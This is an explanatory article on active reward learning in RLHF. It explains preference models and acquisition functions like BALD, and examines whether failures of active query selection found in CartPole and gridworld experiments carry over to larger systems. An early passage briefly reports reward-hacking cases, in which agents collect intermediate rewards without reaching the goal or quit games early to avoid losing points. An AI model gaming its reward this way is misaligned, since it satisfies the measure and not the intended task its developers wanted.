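# Active reward learning: do failures found in toy environments carry over to complex ones?

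## What is active reward learning, and what counts as transfer?

Active reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for teaching a program what people want. The program shows a person two examples of its behaviour, the person says which is better, and a model learns to score behaviour from many such answers. The methods are called "active" because they pick the comparisons whose answers should be most useful, whereas a plain method picks them at random. Active reward learning is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models.

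Active reward learning should save effort by choosing questions well, but in small test environments it has often saved none. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Nobody knows in general whether these explanations hold in larger settings, partly because "hold" can mean more than one thing.

### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning concerns an agent, which is a program that takes actions, and an environment, usually a simulated one, in which it takes them. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it assigns a probability to every available action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards usually counting for less:

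G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1

Toy environments are small, take little compute to run and have a known true reward. A gridworld is about the simplest example. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019), a master's dissertation at Oxford, uses a four-by-four gridworld in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. It receives +1 for reaching a goal cell, −1 for stepping onto lava and 0 otherwise. The dissertation also uses CartPole, another toy environment, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright.

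The reward in a gridworld can be written in one line, but the reward for most tasks people want machines to do cannot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its designer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases of this, including agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

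Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could watch and score. Demonstrating a task requires being able to do it, and few people can show a many-jointed robot with an unfamiliar body how to walk. Comparing two short recordings only requires recognising the better one. Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. But a comparison conveys at most one bit of information, and asking a person thousands of such questions often does not scale, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*.

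### The preference-learning loop

Christiano and colleagues scaled learning from comparisons up to deep neural networks with a loop that goes roughly as follows.

1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy, and the system stores what it does.
2. The system cuts the stored behaviour into clips, short segments of a second or two, and sends pairs of them to an annotator. Each request is a query and each answer is a label. The annotator may prefer either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the system discards the pair.
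3. A reward model, here a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number, learns to reproduce the labels collected so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, with the reward model's output standing in for the true reward. The new policy behaves differently, and the loop starts again.

The repetition is needed because the behaviour available to label changes as the policy changes. Labels on an untrained agent's behaviour give little help in ranking two competent performances. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training on the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley over and over. Researchers therefore prefer on-policy queries, which draw on the agent's current behaviour rather than its older behaviour or another agent's.

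Implementations differ in how tightly they couple the steps. Christiano and colleagues ran all the steps at once, so the policy trained on a reward model that kept changing. Clarke's basic protocol works in rounds. Each round fits the reward model fully to the labels collected so far, discards the agent, and trains a new one to convergence. This takes more computation, but it ensures that a poor result isn't caused by an agent retaining behavior it learned from an outdated reward.

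The annotator can be a person or a program. Both studies relied heavily on a program that reads the true reward and reports which clip earned more. It answers instantly and makes no mistakes, and the experimenter can judge the final policy against the same true reward. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the delays and variability of human answers may explain why so many studies use simulated ones. The loop also applies to language models, where a prompt replaces the state, two responses replace the two clips, and the annotator is often a second language model.

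### From rewards to predicted answers

To learn from comparisons, the system needs a rule that turns rewards into predicted labels. Write r̂(s, a) for the reward model's output at state s and action a, and R̂(A) for the sum of those outputs over clip A. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that the annotator prefers A to B:

P(A ≻ B) = exp R̂(A) / [exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)]

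Dividing top and bottom by exp R̂(A) shows that only the difference between the clips matters:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(R̂(B) − R̂(A))]

If the totals are equal, the probability is 0.5. A lead of 1 for clip A makes it 0.73, and a lead of 3 makes it 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the probability when the clips are equally long, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the reward model's outputs to a mean of zero and a constant spread before using them to train the agent.

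Fitting the reward model means finding the r̂ that minimises the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs:

loss = −Σ [μ(A) ln P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) ln P(B ≻ A)]

Here μ records the label. If the annotator preferred A, then μ(A) = 1 and μ(B) = 0. If the annotator preferred B, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are 0.5. A prediction of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the loss when the annotator agrees with it and 3.0 when the annotator disagrees, so confident errors dominate the fit. A tie moves the two totals closer together.

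Several variants adjust for how reliable the annotator is. Zhou and Biyik multiply the totals by a parameter β, which is small for an annotator who answers almost at random and large for one who nearly always picks the better clip. Christiano and colleagues assume that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the comparison, so the predicted probability never rises above 0.95.

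Bradley-Terry is still the most common objective for reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the canonical choice for language models. But it is an approximation, since what people value may not reduce to a single number. Real labels also reflect factors such as fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

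### Choosing what to ask

Random selection, the baseline that active selection must beat, draws queries uniformly from the available pairs. Active selection scores each candidate pair with an acquisition function, a formula that estimates how informative the answer will be, and sends the highest-scoring pairs to the annotator.

Scoring every candidate pair soon becomes impractical, because n clips make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or almost half a million for a thousand clips. Christiano et al. and Clarke therefore both drew a random pool of pairs ten times larger than the number of queries they wanted, and scored only the pairs in that pool. The acquisition size is the number of queries the rule picks at once, before the reward model learns from any of the answers.

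A useful score has to reflect how uncertain the reward model is, and a single network gives a poor estimate of this. The usual solution is to train an ensemble of reward models, each starting from different random weights and using a different random sample of the labels. Christiano and colleagues used three models and Clarke used five. The models should agree on a comparison if the labels settle it, and may differ otherwise.

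Write pᵢ for the probability that member i of T gives to "A is better", and p̄ for the average over members. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer measures how unpredictable it is:

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and has a maximum of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, when p is 0.5. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and this maximum equals one bit.) Clarke tested four acquisition functions that *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) had compared on image classification. Their forms for a choice between two clips are given below, with their scores for two imaginary queries to a four-member ensemble.

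| Acquisition function | Formula | Members give 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | Members all give 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | h(p̄) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| BALD | h(p̄) − (1/T) Σ h(pᵢ) | 0.495 | 0 |
| Variation ratios | 1 − max(p̄, 1 − p̄) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean standard deviation | √[(1/T) Σ pᵢ² − p̄²] | 0.45 | 0 |

Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) takes the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of its members' predictions. In the split ensemble, the average prediction is 0.5, which has the highest possible entropy, 0.6931. Each member is confident, with an entropy of only 0.1985, so the score is 0.4946. When all four members give 0.5, the average prediction and each member's prediction have an entropy of 0.6931, so the score is 0.

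The average prediction is the same for both queries, but only the one that splits the ensemble is worth asking. Two members of the split ensemble predict that A will almost certainly win and two predict the same for B, so an answer would be strong evidence against one of the pairs. This uncertainty is called epistemic because it comes from what the model has not yet learned, and more labels reduce it. In the unanimous ensemble, every member rates the clips as equally good, and the annotator's choice between them is like a coin toss. More labels cannot remove this noise in the answers, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Clarke gives the example of a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. A classifier may be very unsure of the digit and still learn little from its label.

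Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, arrived at BALD from a more ambitious goal. They wanted the query x whose answer y would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters θ, given the data D so far:

H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | y, x, D]

Computing this directly is very hard. Models can have huge numbers of parameters, and every possible answer to every candidate query would need its own update of the model. But the quantity is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, which is symmetric, so the same number comes from swapping their roles:

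H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ]

The rewritten form uses only the entropies of a yes-or-no answer, and an ensemble can approximate the average over θ. It also shows that no comparison can yield more than one bit, because a yes-or-no answer has at most one bit of entropy. The split ensemble's query yields about 0.71 bits. Houlsby and colleagues also explain a known fault of maximum entropy, which in some demonstrations kept querying points close to the decision boundary or in noisy regions. Maximum entropy lacks the second term, so it does not separate noise in the answers from uncertainty about θ.

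Two of the four functions, maximum entropy and variation ratios, put any pool of pairs in the same order when there are only two possible answers, because both depend only on how close p̄ is to 0.5. Any gap between their results in an experiment on pairwise comparisons therefore comes from chance or from the implementation.

BALD and mean standard deviation both ignore pure noise, but they can still disagree about which query is best. Suppose the ensemble members give probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 on one query, and 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.3 on another. The standard deviation is higher for the first (0.20 against 0.13), while BALD is slightly higher for the second (0.090 against 0.082), because one member's departure from a near-certain prediction is highly informative. Zhou and Biyik define ensemble disagreement, the most common criterion for neural reward models, as the variance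 of the members' predicted labels, which ignores how confident each member is. Four members at 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 therefore get the maximum disagreement score, although their probabilities barely differ.

There were good reasons to expect these methods to work. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gal and colleagues needed 835 labelled images to reach 5% error with random selection, 335 with BALD and 295 with variation ratios. Mean standard deviation, the closest of the four to what Christiano and colleagues used, needed 695. But a set of digits stays fixed while the classifier learns, whereas in reward learning the agent generates the pool, and its behaviour depends on earlier labels. Comparisons are also linked, unlike images. Clarke notes that if A is known to beat B, then learning that B beats C also settles A against C without another comparison, and none of the four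 functions counts that extra information.

### Three senses of transfer

Clarke's experiments in CartPole and the gridworld pointed to several causes of failure, and Clarke ends the dissertation by asking how far those findings would transfer to more complicated environments. Two of the causes depend strongly on the environment: how many labels it takes to learn a good reward model, and how often the agent produces behaviour worth asking about.

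The question matters because the careful work on why active selection fails takes place in toy environments, while the people who would save the most from a working method are training much larger systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names the cost and operational complexity of collecting preference data as one of the main challenges today. Even with unskilled annotators paid the US minimum wage, Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computation. Toy environments avoid both costs, so Clarke could average a first CartPole comparison over 40 runs, while Christiano and colleagues averaged their Atari curves over three. That difference is serious because results in this field vary so much between runs.

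A finding can transfer in three senses:

- The outcome transfers if active selection again fails to beat random selection with the same number of labels.
- The cause transfers if whatever produced the failure in the toy environment also produces it in the complex one.
- The remedy transfers if a change that cured the failure in the toy environment cures it in the complex one too.

The outcome, the cause and the remedy each need different evidence. A head-to-head comparison of active and random selection is enough to establish the outcome. Establishing the cause requires changing only the suspected factor and checking whether the result changes. A remedy has to be tested, and it has to be applied to random selection too where possible, because a change that helps both rules equally gives active selection no advantage.

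The outcome can easily transfer without the other two. A pair of clips is informative if the answer gives the reward model information that it could not already predict. Active and random selection could tie in two environments for different reasons. In the first, half of all pairs are informative and 20 labels are enough to learn the reward, so random selection does well and active selection can save almost no labels. In the second, only one pair in a thousand is informative. A pool of 50 pairs then contains an informative one only about 5% of the time, so the acquisition function usually has nothing good to choose from. Enlarging the pool to 5,000 pairs would raise that 5% to 99% and could give active selection a large lead in the second environment, but it would change very little in the first.

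Clarke found a more extreme case in Acrobot, a task where the agent swings up a two-jointed arm. For some random seeds, the agent solved the task using a reward model with random weights and no training on labels. A tie between query rules on those seeds would not have been due to the rules.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which updates the model directly on labelled pairs of its own responses, without a separate reward model. Active selection brought a negligible improvement in how often judges preferred the trained model's responses, and each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long. The outcome is like the one in CartPole, but the explanation is different. Clarke attributed the CartPole result to the ensemble's uncertainty estimates being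 unreliable when so few labels are needed, while Oh and colleagues point to strong knowledge from pretraining and to on-policy responses so rich that the model can learn enough from random pairs.

That explanation is plausible, but their experiments do not isolate it, and the selection rule could also be the cause. The rule first picks the prompts on which the model's responses vary most, then picks from those the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Under Bradley-Terry, a large gap means a confident prediction, so the second stage favours pairs whose preference labels the model can already predict, which is close to the opposite of what BALD would choose. A different acquisition function might also have tied with random selection, or might have beaten it. The study supports only transfer of the outcome, for one selection rule and models of this size.

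## Which failures were found in CartPole and a small gridworld?

Problems with active selection first appeared in complex environments. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried it on simulated robots and Atari games and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. Two years later, Clarke used CartPole and a gridworld to find out why, so one test of the toy experiments is whether they can explain the earlier failure.

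### The result that needed explaining

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations on their system, removing one component at a time and measuring the effect. The full system queried the pairs on which its three reward models' predictions varied most. One ablation kept all three models but chose queries at random. A program answered the queries using the true reward. The robotics tasks ran in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 700 labels per run and five runs per curve. The Atari games used about 5,500 labels per run and three runs per curve.

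Clarke reads the outcome as mixed, with active selection better on some tasks, no different on others and worse on the rest. Others have drawn firmer, opposite conclusions. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues returned to random selection in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) because selecting by the ensemble's uncertainty estimates had not done better and had slowed updates to the reward model. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) cites earlier work on robotics and Atari as a positive result for active selection, apparently referring to the same experiments.

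Christiano and colleagues called their measure of uncertainty crude and suggested choosing queries by the expected value of the information instead. But the measure is only one possible cause of the failure. In the robotics tasks, for example, a quarter of the labels covered the behaviour of an untrained agent at the start, when the ensemble had learned little that could guide the choice of queries.

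### Seven possible causes

Clarke drew up seven hypotheses:

1. The system never retrains its reward model from scratch. Christiano and colleagues kept training the same networks as labels arrived, so the networks saw early labels far more often than late ones, and their uncertainty about recent behaviour may have stayed too high. On Atari they kept only the latest 3,000 labels to give new ones more weight, but Clarke saw no clear reason why this should produce reliable estimates.
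2. The acquisition size is too large. The highest-scoring pairs in a pool may all ask nearly the same thing.
3. The acquisition function is a bad choice. Christiano and colleagues used only the spread of the ensemble's predictions, and Gal and colleagues had found that a score of this kind did about as well as random selection on handwritten digits.
4. The method of estimating uncertainty is a bad choice. Ensembles are one option among several.
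5. The uncertainty estimates are poor in general, because of bad settings, a software bug, or formulas that do not suit comparisons.
6. The reward is too easy to learn, so the reward model becomes good before its uncertainty estimates do.
7. Informative behaviour is so rare that little or none of it reaches the pool.

The first four failures concern choices a designer can change without changing the environment. The last two depend on the environment and the task, so they matter most for whether failures carry over to complex environments.

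### How the tests worked

Clarke adapted the training loop of Ibarz and colleagues, leaving out its human demonstrations and adding active selection. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the return from each available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The five-network ensemble scored ten random pairs for every label needed, and a program labelled the highest-scoring pairs using the true reward.

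The system stored each new agent's behaviour throughout training, so the next pool mixed clumsy early behaviour with that of an agent that had learned all it could from the current reward model. The main measure was the number of labels needed before an agent reached the fixed score at which the environment counted as solved.

In CartPole, the labelling program needed a different reward from the standard one. The standard reward gives +1 for every step until the episode ends, so any two clips of equal length have the same total and every comparison would be a tie. Clarke had the program use −1 for a failure and 0 for every other step. A failure means that the pole tilts more than 15 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Two clips without a failure still tie under this reward. Clarke still used the standard reward to measure how well the trained agents performed.

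In the first comparison, which followed agents up to 150 labels, BALD and random selection did about equally well, and the other three acquisition functions did no better. Even in this simple task, adding labels sometimes produced a worse agent, and Clarke needed 40 runs to shrink the error bars to a useful size.

### Retraining, batch size and the choice of score

Clarke tested retraining the reward model from scratch, with five labels per round and 20 runs for each version. Retraining reduced the number of labels needed for both random selection and BALD, but the two performed about equally well with or without it. Not retraining from scratch may have harmed the uncertainty estimates, but it cannot have been the main reason BALD did no better than random selection, because BALD still had no clear advantage with retraining. A simpler explanation for the reduction in labels is that retraining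 gives every label equal weight, which improves the reward model however the queries are chosen.

The case against large batches starts with the fact that adding up BALD scores overcounts the information in similar queries. In the split ensemble from the previous section, two members are nearly sure that clip A is better and two are nearly sure of the opposite, so a query on that pair scores 0.49 nats. If the pool holds two near-identical copies of the pair, adding their scores gives 0.99 nats. But the answers can at most reveal which half of the ensemble is right, which is no more than 0.69 nats of information, so the second label adds much less than its score implies.

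In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) tripled a set of handwritten digits by adding two slightly noisy copies of every image, then used BALD to pick ten images at a time. BALD did worse than random selection.

In CartPole, BALD solved the task with fewer labels at an acquisition size of 1 than at 10. Clarke calls this good evidence that large batches cause failure, but the comparison used only six runs at size 1, against 20 at size 10. The two sizes also differed in how often agents were tested. Under the protocol as Clarke describes it, a new agent is trained and tested after every label at size 1, but only after every tenth label at size 10. When performance is erratic, more frequent tests give more chances to cross the threshold early, so some of the improvement may come from the testing schedule. A random-selection run with one label per round would have shown how much.

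Training an agent after every label was also slow. For most later experiments, Clarke drew one pool per round, picked one pair at a time from it, retrained the reward model after each answer, and trained a new agent only when the round's labels were complete. This kept the benefit of small batches and avoided most of the extra training time.

With retraining and an acquisition size of 1, Clarke compared seven versions of the system over 20 runs each. Four used the ensemble, each with one of the four acquisition functions. A fifth used BALD with MC-dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by switching off a random part of it on each pass. The other two picked queries at random, one with an ensemble and one with a single reward model, to check whether any gain came from the ensemble itself. All seven improved on the earlier experiments, but active selection still showed no significant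 advantage over random selection.

This counts against the suspicion that Christiano and colleagues had merely picked a crude score, at least in CartPole. But the evidence is narrower than it appears. Maximum entropy and variation ratios always rank pairs identically when there are two possible answers, so the four functions amount to three, and Clarke tried MC-dropout only with BALD. Part of the improvement over earlier experiments came from extensive tuning of the DQN agent in between, so label counts can be compared within an experiment but not between experiments.

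### Repeated CartPole

Perhaps no acquisition function helped because they all relied on bad estimates. To check this, Clarke added duplicates to the pool, an idea borrowed from Kirsch and colleagues. Each round originally started with 50 pairs and required five labels. Clarke added 50 exact copies of one pair, so 51 of the 100 pairs were identical, and called this version Repeated CartPole.

Random selection should do poorly in this pool because five random draws contain on average only about 3.4 different pairs, so almost a third of the labels are redundant. BALD should avoid this problem if its scores work as intended, because every copy of a pair should score close to zero once the ensemble has learned the answer. Over 20 runs, BALD needed about as many labels as in ordinary CartPole and random selection did poorly, as predicted.

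The experiment makes a crippling bug unlikely. But it is an easy test of the uncertainty estimates, because the ensemble has just trained to convergence on the copied pair. In normal use, active selection has to rank pairs that the ensemble has never seen, which this experiment barely tests. This was also the only CartPole experiment in which active selection beat random selection, and Clarke had built the pool so that random selection would waste labels.

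### Was CartPole too easy?

By this stage CartPole took only about 30 labels to solve. Clarke argued that this was too few for active selection to help, because early in training the uncertainty estimates are unreliable and may be biased, while random selection has no such bias. If the reward model is already good by the time the estimates become reliable, active selection has no chance to help.

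Clarke based his estimate of how many labels are too few on the digit experiments of Gal and colleagues, in which BALD and random selection performed alike until about the 50th label. That number does not carry over easily to reward models, because it comes from curves averaged over three repetitions for a dropout network that classified digits into ten classes. The system also picked ten images at a time, so 50 labels meant only five rounds of selection. A reward model that predicts one of two answers and updates after every label might need fewer or more than 50 labels before its uncertainty is useful.

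Clarke looked for direct evidence in the BALD scores. The average score was higher in Repeated CartPole (0.16, standard error 0.02) than in ordinary CartPole (0.06, standard error 0.01), with four repeats. It should have been lower, because a pool full of copies should contain less information. Clarke concluded that the estimates were poor with so few labels.

The make-up of the pool may also explain the result, since the average counts the copied pair 51 times. If the other pairs still averaged 0.06, the copied pair would have to average about 0.26 to raise the pool's average to 0.16. A randomly picked pair should score no higher than the rest on average, so copying it should make the result noisier without systematically raising it. With four repeats, chance may still account for some of the gap.

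A more serious possibility is that the size of the score means little at this stage of training. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on sets of different sizes and measured the same quantity. In theory, it should fall as the training set grows. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it rose until the classifiers had about a thousand images and only then began to fall. Below that point, images the ensemble got wrong scored about the same as images it got right. In this range, an ensemble that has learned more can have a higher score, so comparing 0.16 with 0.06 does not show which estimates are worse.

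Something similar can happen in a reward model. Suppose that the four members of an ensemble have learned almost nothing and give probabilities of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 for a pair. BALD scores the pair at about 0.0002 nats, practically the same as a pair that the ensemble has learned is a tie. This is because BALD is designed to give low scores when the members agree, even if they are all unsure.

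Active selection depends only on how the scores rank the pairs within one pool, and the average score doesn't show whether that ranking is good. The comparison of averages therefore shows that the scores are flawed as estimates of information, but not that BALD picked bad queries. A direct check would compare each pair's score with how much the reward model improved after learning the answer for that pair.

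Fellaji and Pennerath also found that, with simpler networks on handwritten digits, uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, as theory predicts. The number of labels needed before the estimates become informative therefore seems to depend on the network and the data, rather than being fixed. A harder environment needs more labels, but it may also need a larger reward model, whose uncertainty estimates take more data to become useful. In that case, having more than 50 labels would not guarantee informative estimates.

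### The gridworld without lava and with it

Clarke next tried to reproduce the pattern in a second environment, a four-by-four gridworld. In the simplest version, the agent always starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the bottom left. The agent sees the colour of every cell. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the agent solves the environment when its average return over 100 episodes exceeds 0.95.

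When an agent moved at random in this grid, 17% of its clips reached the goal. About 28% of random pairs therefore contain one clip that reaches the goal and one that does not, so random selection finds a useful comparison every three or four labels. Clarke predicted that BALD would not beat random selection here, and it did not. But this result comes from a single run, and Clarke had needed 40 runs to get a clear picture of CartPole.

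BALD's scores in that run were low for the first ten labels, high from the tenth to the thirtieth, and low again up to the fortieth. Clarke considers the low early scores a mistake by the ensemble, since it had the most to learn then. The rise and fall resembles what Fellaji and Pennerath saw on CIFAR-10. The pattern is also consistent with unanimous indecision, because about 72% of random pairs in this grid are ties, and a reward model trained mostly on ties learns to predict more of them.

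Clarke made the gridworld harder by adding a lava cell close to the goal. About 95% of a random agent's clips then earned no reward, 4% touched the lava and 1% reached the goal. Active selection needed fewer labels than random selection in this grid, the first time it had done so without planted copies. BALD again did worse with an acquisition size of 10 than with 1. All these results come from three random seeds.

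Selection probably had room to help because random pairs rarely show the goal. About 2% of them include a clip that reaches it, so random selection yields a query about the goal roughly once in 50 labels. A pool of 50 pairs, the number Clarke drew per round before adding copies in Repeated CartPole, contains at least one such pair about 63% of the time. An acquisition function that recognises the pair can include it in that round's five queries, whereas random selection would include it only one time in ten. These figures describe an untrained agent, and the mix of clips changes as agents improve.

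In the lava grid, variation ratios did significantly worse than mean standard deviation, probably because of the number of ties. About 90% of random pairs contain two clips with zero reward, and a well-trained ensemble gives such a pair a probability of 0.5. Variation ratios treats 0.5 as the most uncertain prediction possible, so it keeps requesting labels for ties that the ensemble already predicts correctly. Mean standard deviation and BALD both score these pairs at zero. If this explanation is right, the choice of acquisition function matters in environments with many ties, even though it made no visible difference in CartPole.

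Random selection also seemed to do worse with an ensemble of reward models than with a single one. Early in the project, the same pattern had led Clarke to find a bug in the code, which failed to normalise each network's rewards separately. With only three seeds, the later result may be chance, or it may indicate another bug of that kind. Either way, it affects the apparent benefit of active selection, because the active methods used an ensemble and the fairest baseline for them is random selection with the same ensemble.

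### A rule for when active selection should help

Clarke's conclusions amount to a rule with three cases:

1. If a good reward model takes only a small number of labels, expect no gain. The uncertainty estimates are still poor when the learning is over.
2. If it takes many labels but the agent rarely produces informative behaviour, expect no gain. The pool has nothing good in it to select, and random selection will probably fail as well.
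3. If it takes many labels and some informative pairs usually reach the pool, expect active selection to beat random selection.

The border between the second and third cases depends on the pool as well as the environment. If a fraction q of all pairs is informative and the pool holds M pairs, it contains at least one informative pair with probability

1 − (1 − q)^M

This is about 63% when Mq is 1 and about 95% when Mq is 3. With q at 2% and a pool of 50, the lava grid would be right at the border, and a larger pool could move it firmly into the third case.

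The rule assumes that the designer retrains the reward model from scratch and picks queries one at a time. The evidence for its cases is also uneven. Several CartPole experiments of 20 or more runs support the first case, as does one run in the plain gridworld. Three seeds in the lava grid support the third. No toy experiment produced the second case. Clarke argued for it from the Atari driving game Enduro, where Christiano and colleagues had found that an agent exploring at random seldom passes another car. Few clips then show good driving, and no selection method can pick clips of behavior the agent has not produced.

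The contrast between the two gridworlds is the main evidence that the environment determines the outcome, but several things changed between them, and running more seeds would not separate their effects. Adding lava made the reward harder to learn and informative clips rarer. Clarke also shortened the clips to a single step for the lava grid, reasoning that single steps carry most of the information about this task. A one-step clip shows the agent reaching the goal far less often than a longer clip does, so part of the drop from 17% to 1% must come from the shorter clips, not the lava.

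Clip length can change the number of labels needed even when the environment stays the same. On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that matching their results with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. *LEMUR* (2026) reports that at a fixed number of labels, the amount of behaviour in each query matters much more than which segments the system selects. The lava result may therefore owe as much to clip length as to the grid's layout. It shows that active selection can win in a toy environment, but not which of the three changes was responsible.

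The rule also doesn't fully explain the mixed results that prompted the work. The robotics tasks used 700 labels, far more than CartPole needed, so they probably fall outside the first case. In the other two cases, active selection should beat or match random selection, but Christiano and colleagues found that it did harm. Redundant batches, which can make BALD perform worse than random selection, and the lack of retraining are better candidate explanations. But Clarke did not rerun the robotics or Atari tasks with those two practices corrected, so the toy experiments narrowed the possible causes without identifying which one produced the original results.

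The labelling program in the gridworld rewarded only reaching the goal and penalised only touching lava, so it labelled all other pairs of clips as ties. Clarke later wrote that such a sparse reward was far from ideal, because a test environment should produce preferences similar to a person's. Someone watching the grid would probably prefer a step towards the goal to a step away from it, which would make many of those ties informative. Human annotators did this in Enduro, where they rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Christiano and colleagues also reported that ties never made up a large majority of their Atari data, even in games with sparse rewards. In the lava grid, ties made up about nine in ten of the pairs available at the start, as much because of the labelling program as because of the environment.

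## Does active selection still fail to help when few labels are needed?

CartPole took only about 30 labels to solve, and Clarke argued that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were still poor when learning ended. Active-learning researchers call this the cold-start problem and have studied it more closely in image classification than in reward learning. Active selection also often fails to beat random selection in language models. But those failures mostly come after thousands of labels, so a cold start can explain them only if the estimates stay poor for much longer than Clarke supposed.

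### How a cold start works

Suppose five reward models start from different random weights and an annotator labels one pair of clips. All five can fit that label exactly, as could many other reward functions, so their predictions on every other pair depend mostly on their starting weights and the biases of their shared design. Their predictions may differ on a pair whose label would improve them little, or match on a pair where all five are wrong. BALD gives the first pair a high score and the second a low one.

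Selecting clips by bad scores can do more harm than selecting them at random. A random sample is unrepresentative only by chance, but a rule that follows bad scores can keep selecting the same odd kind of clip, so the next ensemble learns from a skewed sample. As labels accumulate, the ensemble members start to agree where the labels settle the answer, and their disagreement predicts their errors better.

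A rough calculation shows how much this delay costs. Suppose random selection needs N labels to produce a good reward model. The uncertainty estimates are useless for the first n₀ labels, and after that each actively chosen label is worth k random ones. Active selection then needs n₀ + (N − n₀)/k labels, so the share of labels it saves is

saving = (1 − n₀/N)(1 − 1/k) if N is larger than n₀, and 0 otherwise

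With Clarke's rough figure of 50 labels for n₀ and a k of 2, active selection saves nothing when N is 30, as in CartPole. When N is 60, it saves 8% of the labels, and raising k to 10 would increase that only to 15%. When N is 700, the number of labels in the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, it saves 46%.

The calculation favors active selection because it assumes that the early scores do no harm. It also treats n₀ as fixed, but n₀ may grow with the complexity of the environment, so a more complex environment avoids the cold-start problem only if N grows faster than n₀.

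### Small budgets favour the opposite choice

Poor uncertainty estimates may be only part of the problem. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argue in *Active Learning on a Budget* that when labels are few, uncertain examples are the wrong ones to label, even if the learner could identify them perfectly.

Their argument uses a simple model in which the data fall into an easy region and a hard one, and the learner masters each region separately. In their example, 80% of the data are easy, and the hard region needs ten times as many labels to reach the same error. With m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one, the total error is

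error = 0.8 e^(−m₁) + 0.2 e^(−0.1 m₂)

The units of m are arbitrary. At the start, labelling more easy examples reduces the error at a rate of 0.8, against 0.02 for hard examples, so easy examples are 40 times as valuable. Their value then drops quickly as the learner's error on them shrinks. If the labels so far are a random sample, the two rates become equal at a total of about 4.7 units, and after that hard examples are more valuable. Hacohen and colleagues prove that the preference reverses in this way for a broad class of learning curves.

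They tested the idea on image classifiers, labelling an average of one to ten images per class in each round. Every standard method they tried, including BALD, did about as well as random selection or worse. Their own method, TypiClust, did much better. It groups the unlabelled images into clusters and requests a label for the most typical image in each of the largest clusters without a label. With ten labelled images from CIFAR-10, and a learner that also trained on the unlabelled images, TypiClust reached 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 percentage points more than random selection.

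That result suggests that Clarke's first case may apply only to uncertainty-based selection. CartPole needed too few labels for that kind of selection to help, but a rule that looks for typical behaviour, which Clarke did not try, might have done better. What counts as few labels also depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the standard methods had no advantage over random selection in small-budget experiments that used up to about 2,500 labels.

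Hacohen and colleagues tested whether uncertainty methods fail because their estimates are poor or because uncertain images are the wrong ones to choose. They trained a network on all the labels in CIFAR-10 and used its confidence to choose images for a new network that had seen only ten labels. Choosing the images on which the fully trained network was least confident did even worse than the usual uncertainty methods. The researchers suggest that errors in the usual methods' estimates help by making their choices more like random selection.

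This is good evidence that difficult images are a poor place to start. It is weaker evidence against BALD, which aims to select the images whose labels would teach the current model the most. A fully trained network's confidence shows which images remain ambiguous after training, but not which ones would be most informative to a model that has seen few labels. An accurate BALD score could therefore still be useful early on.

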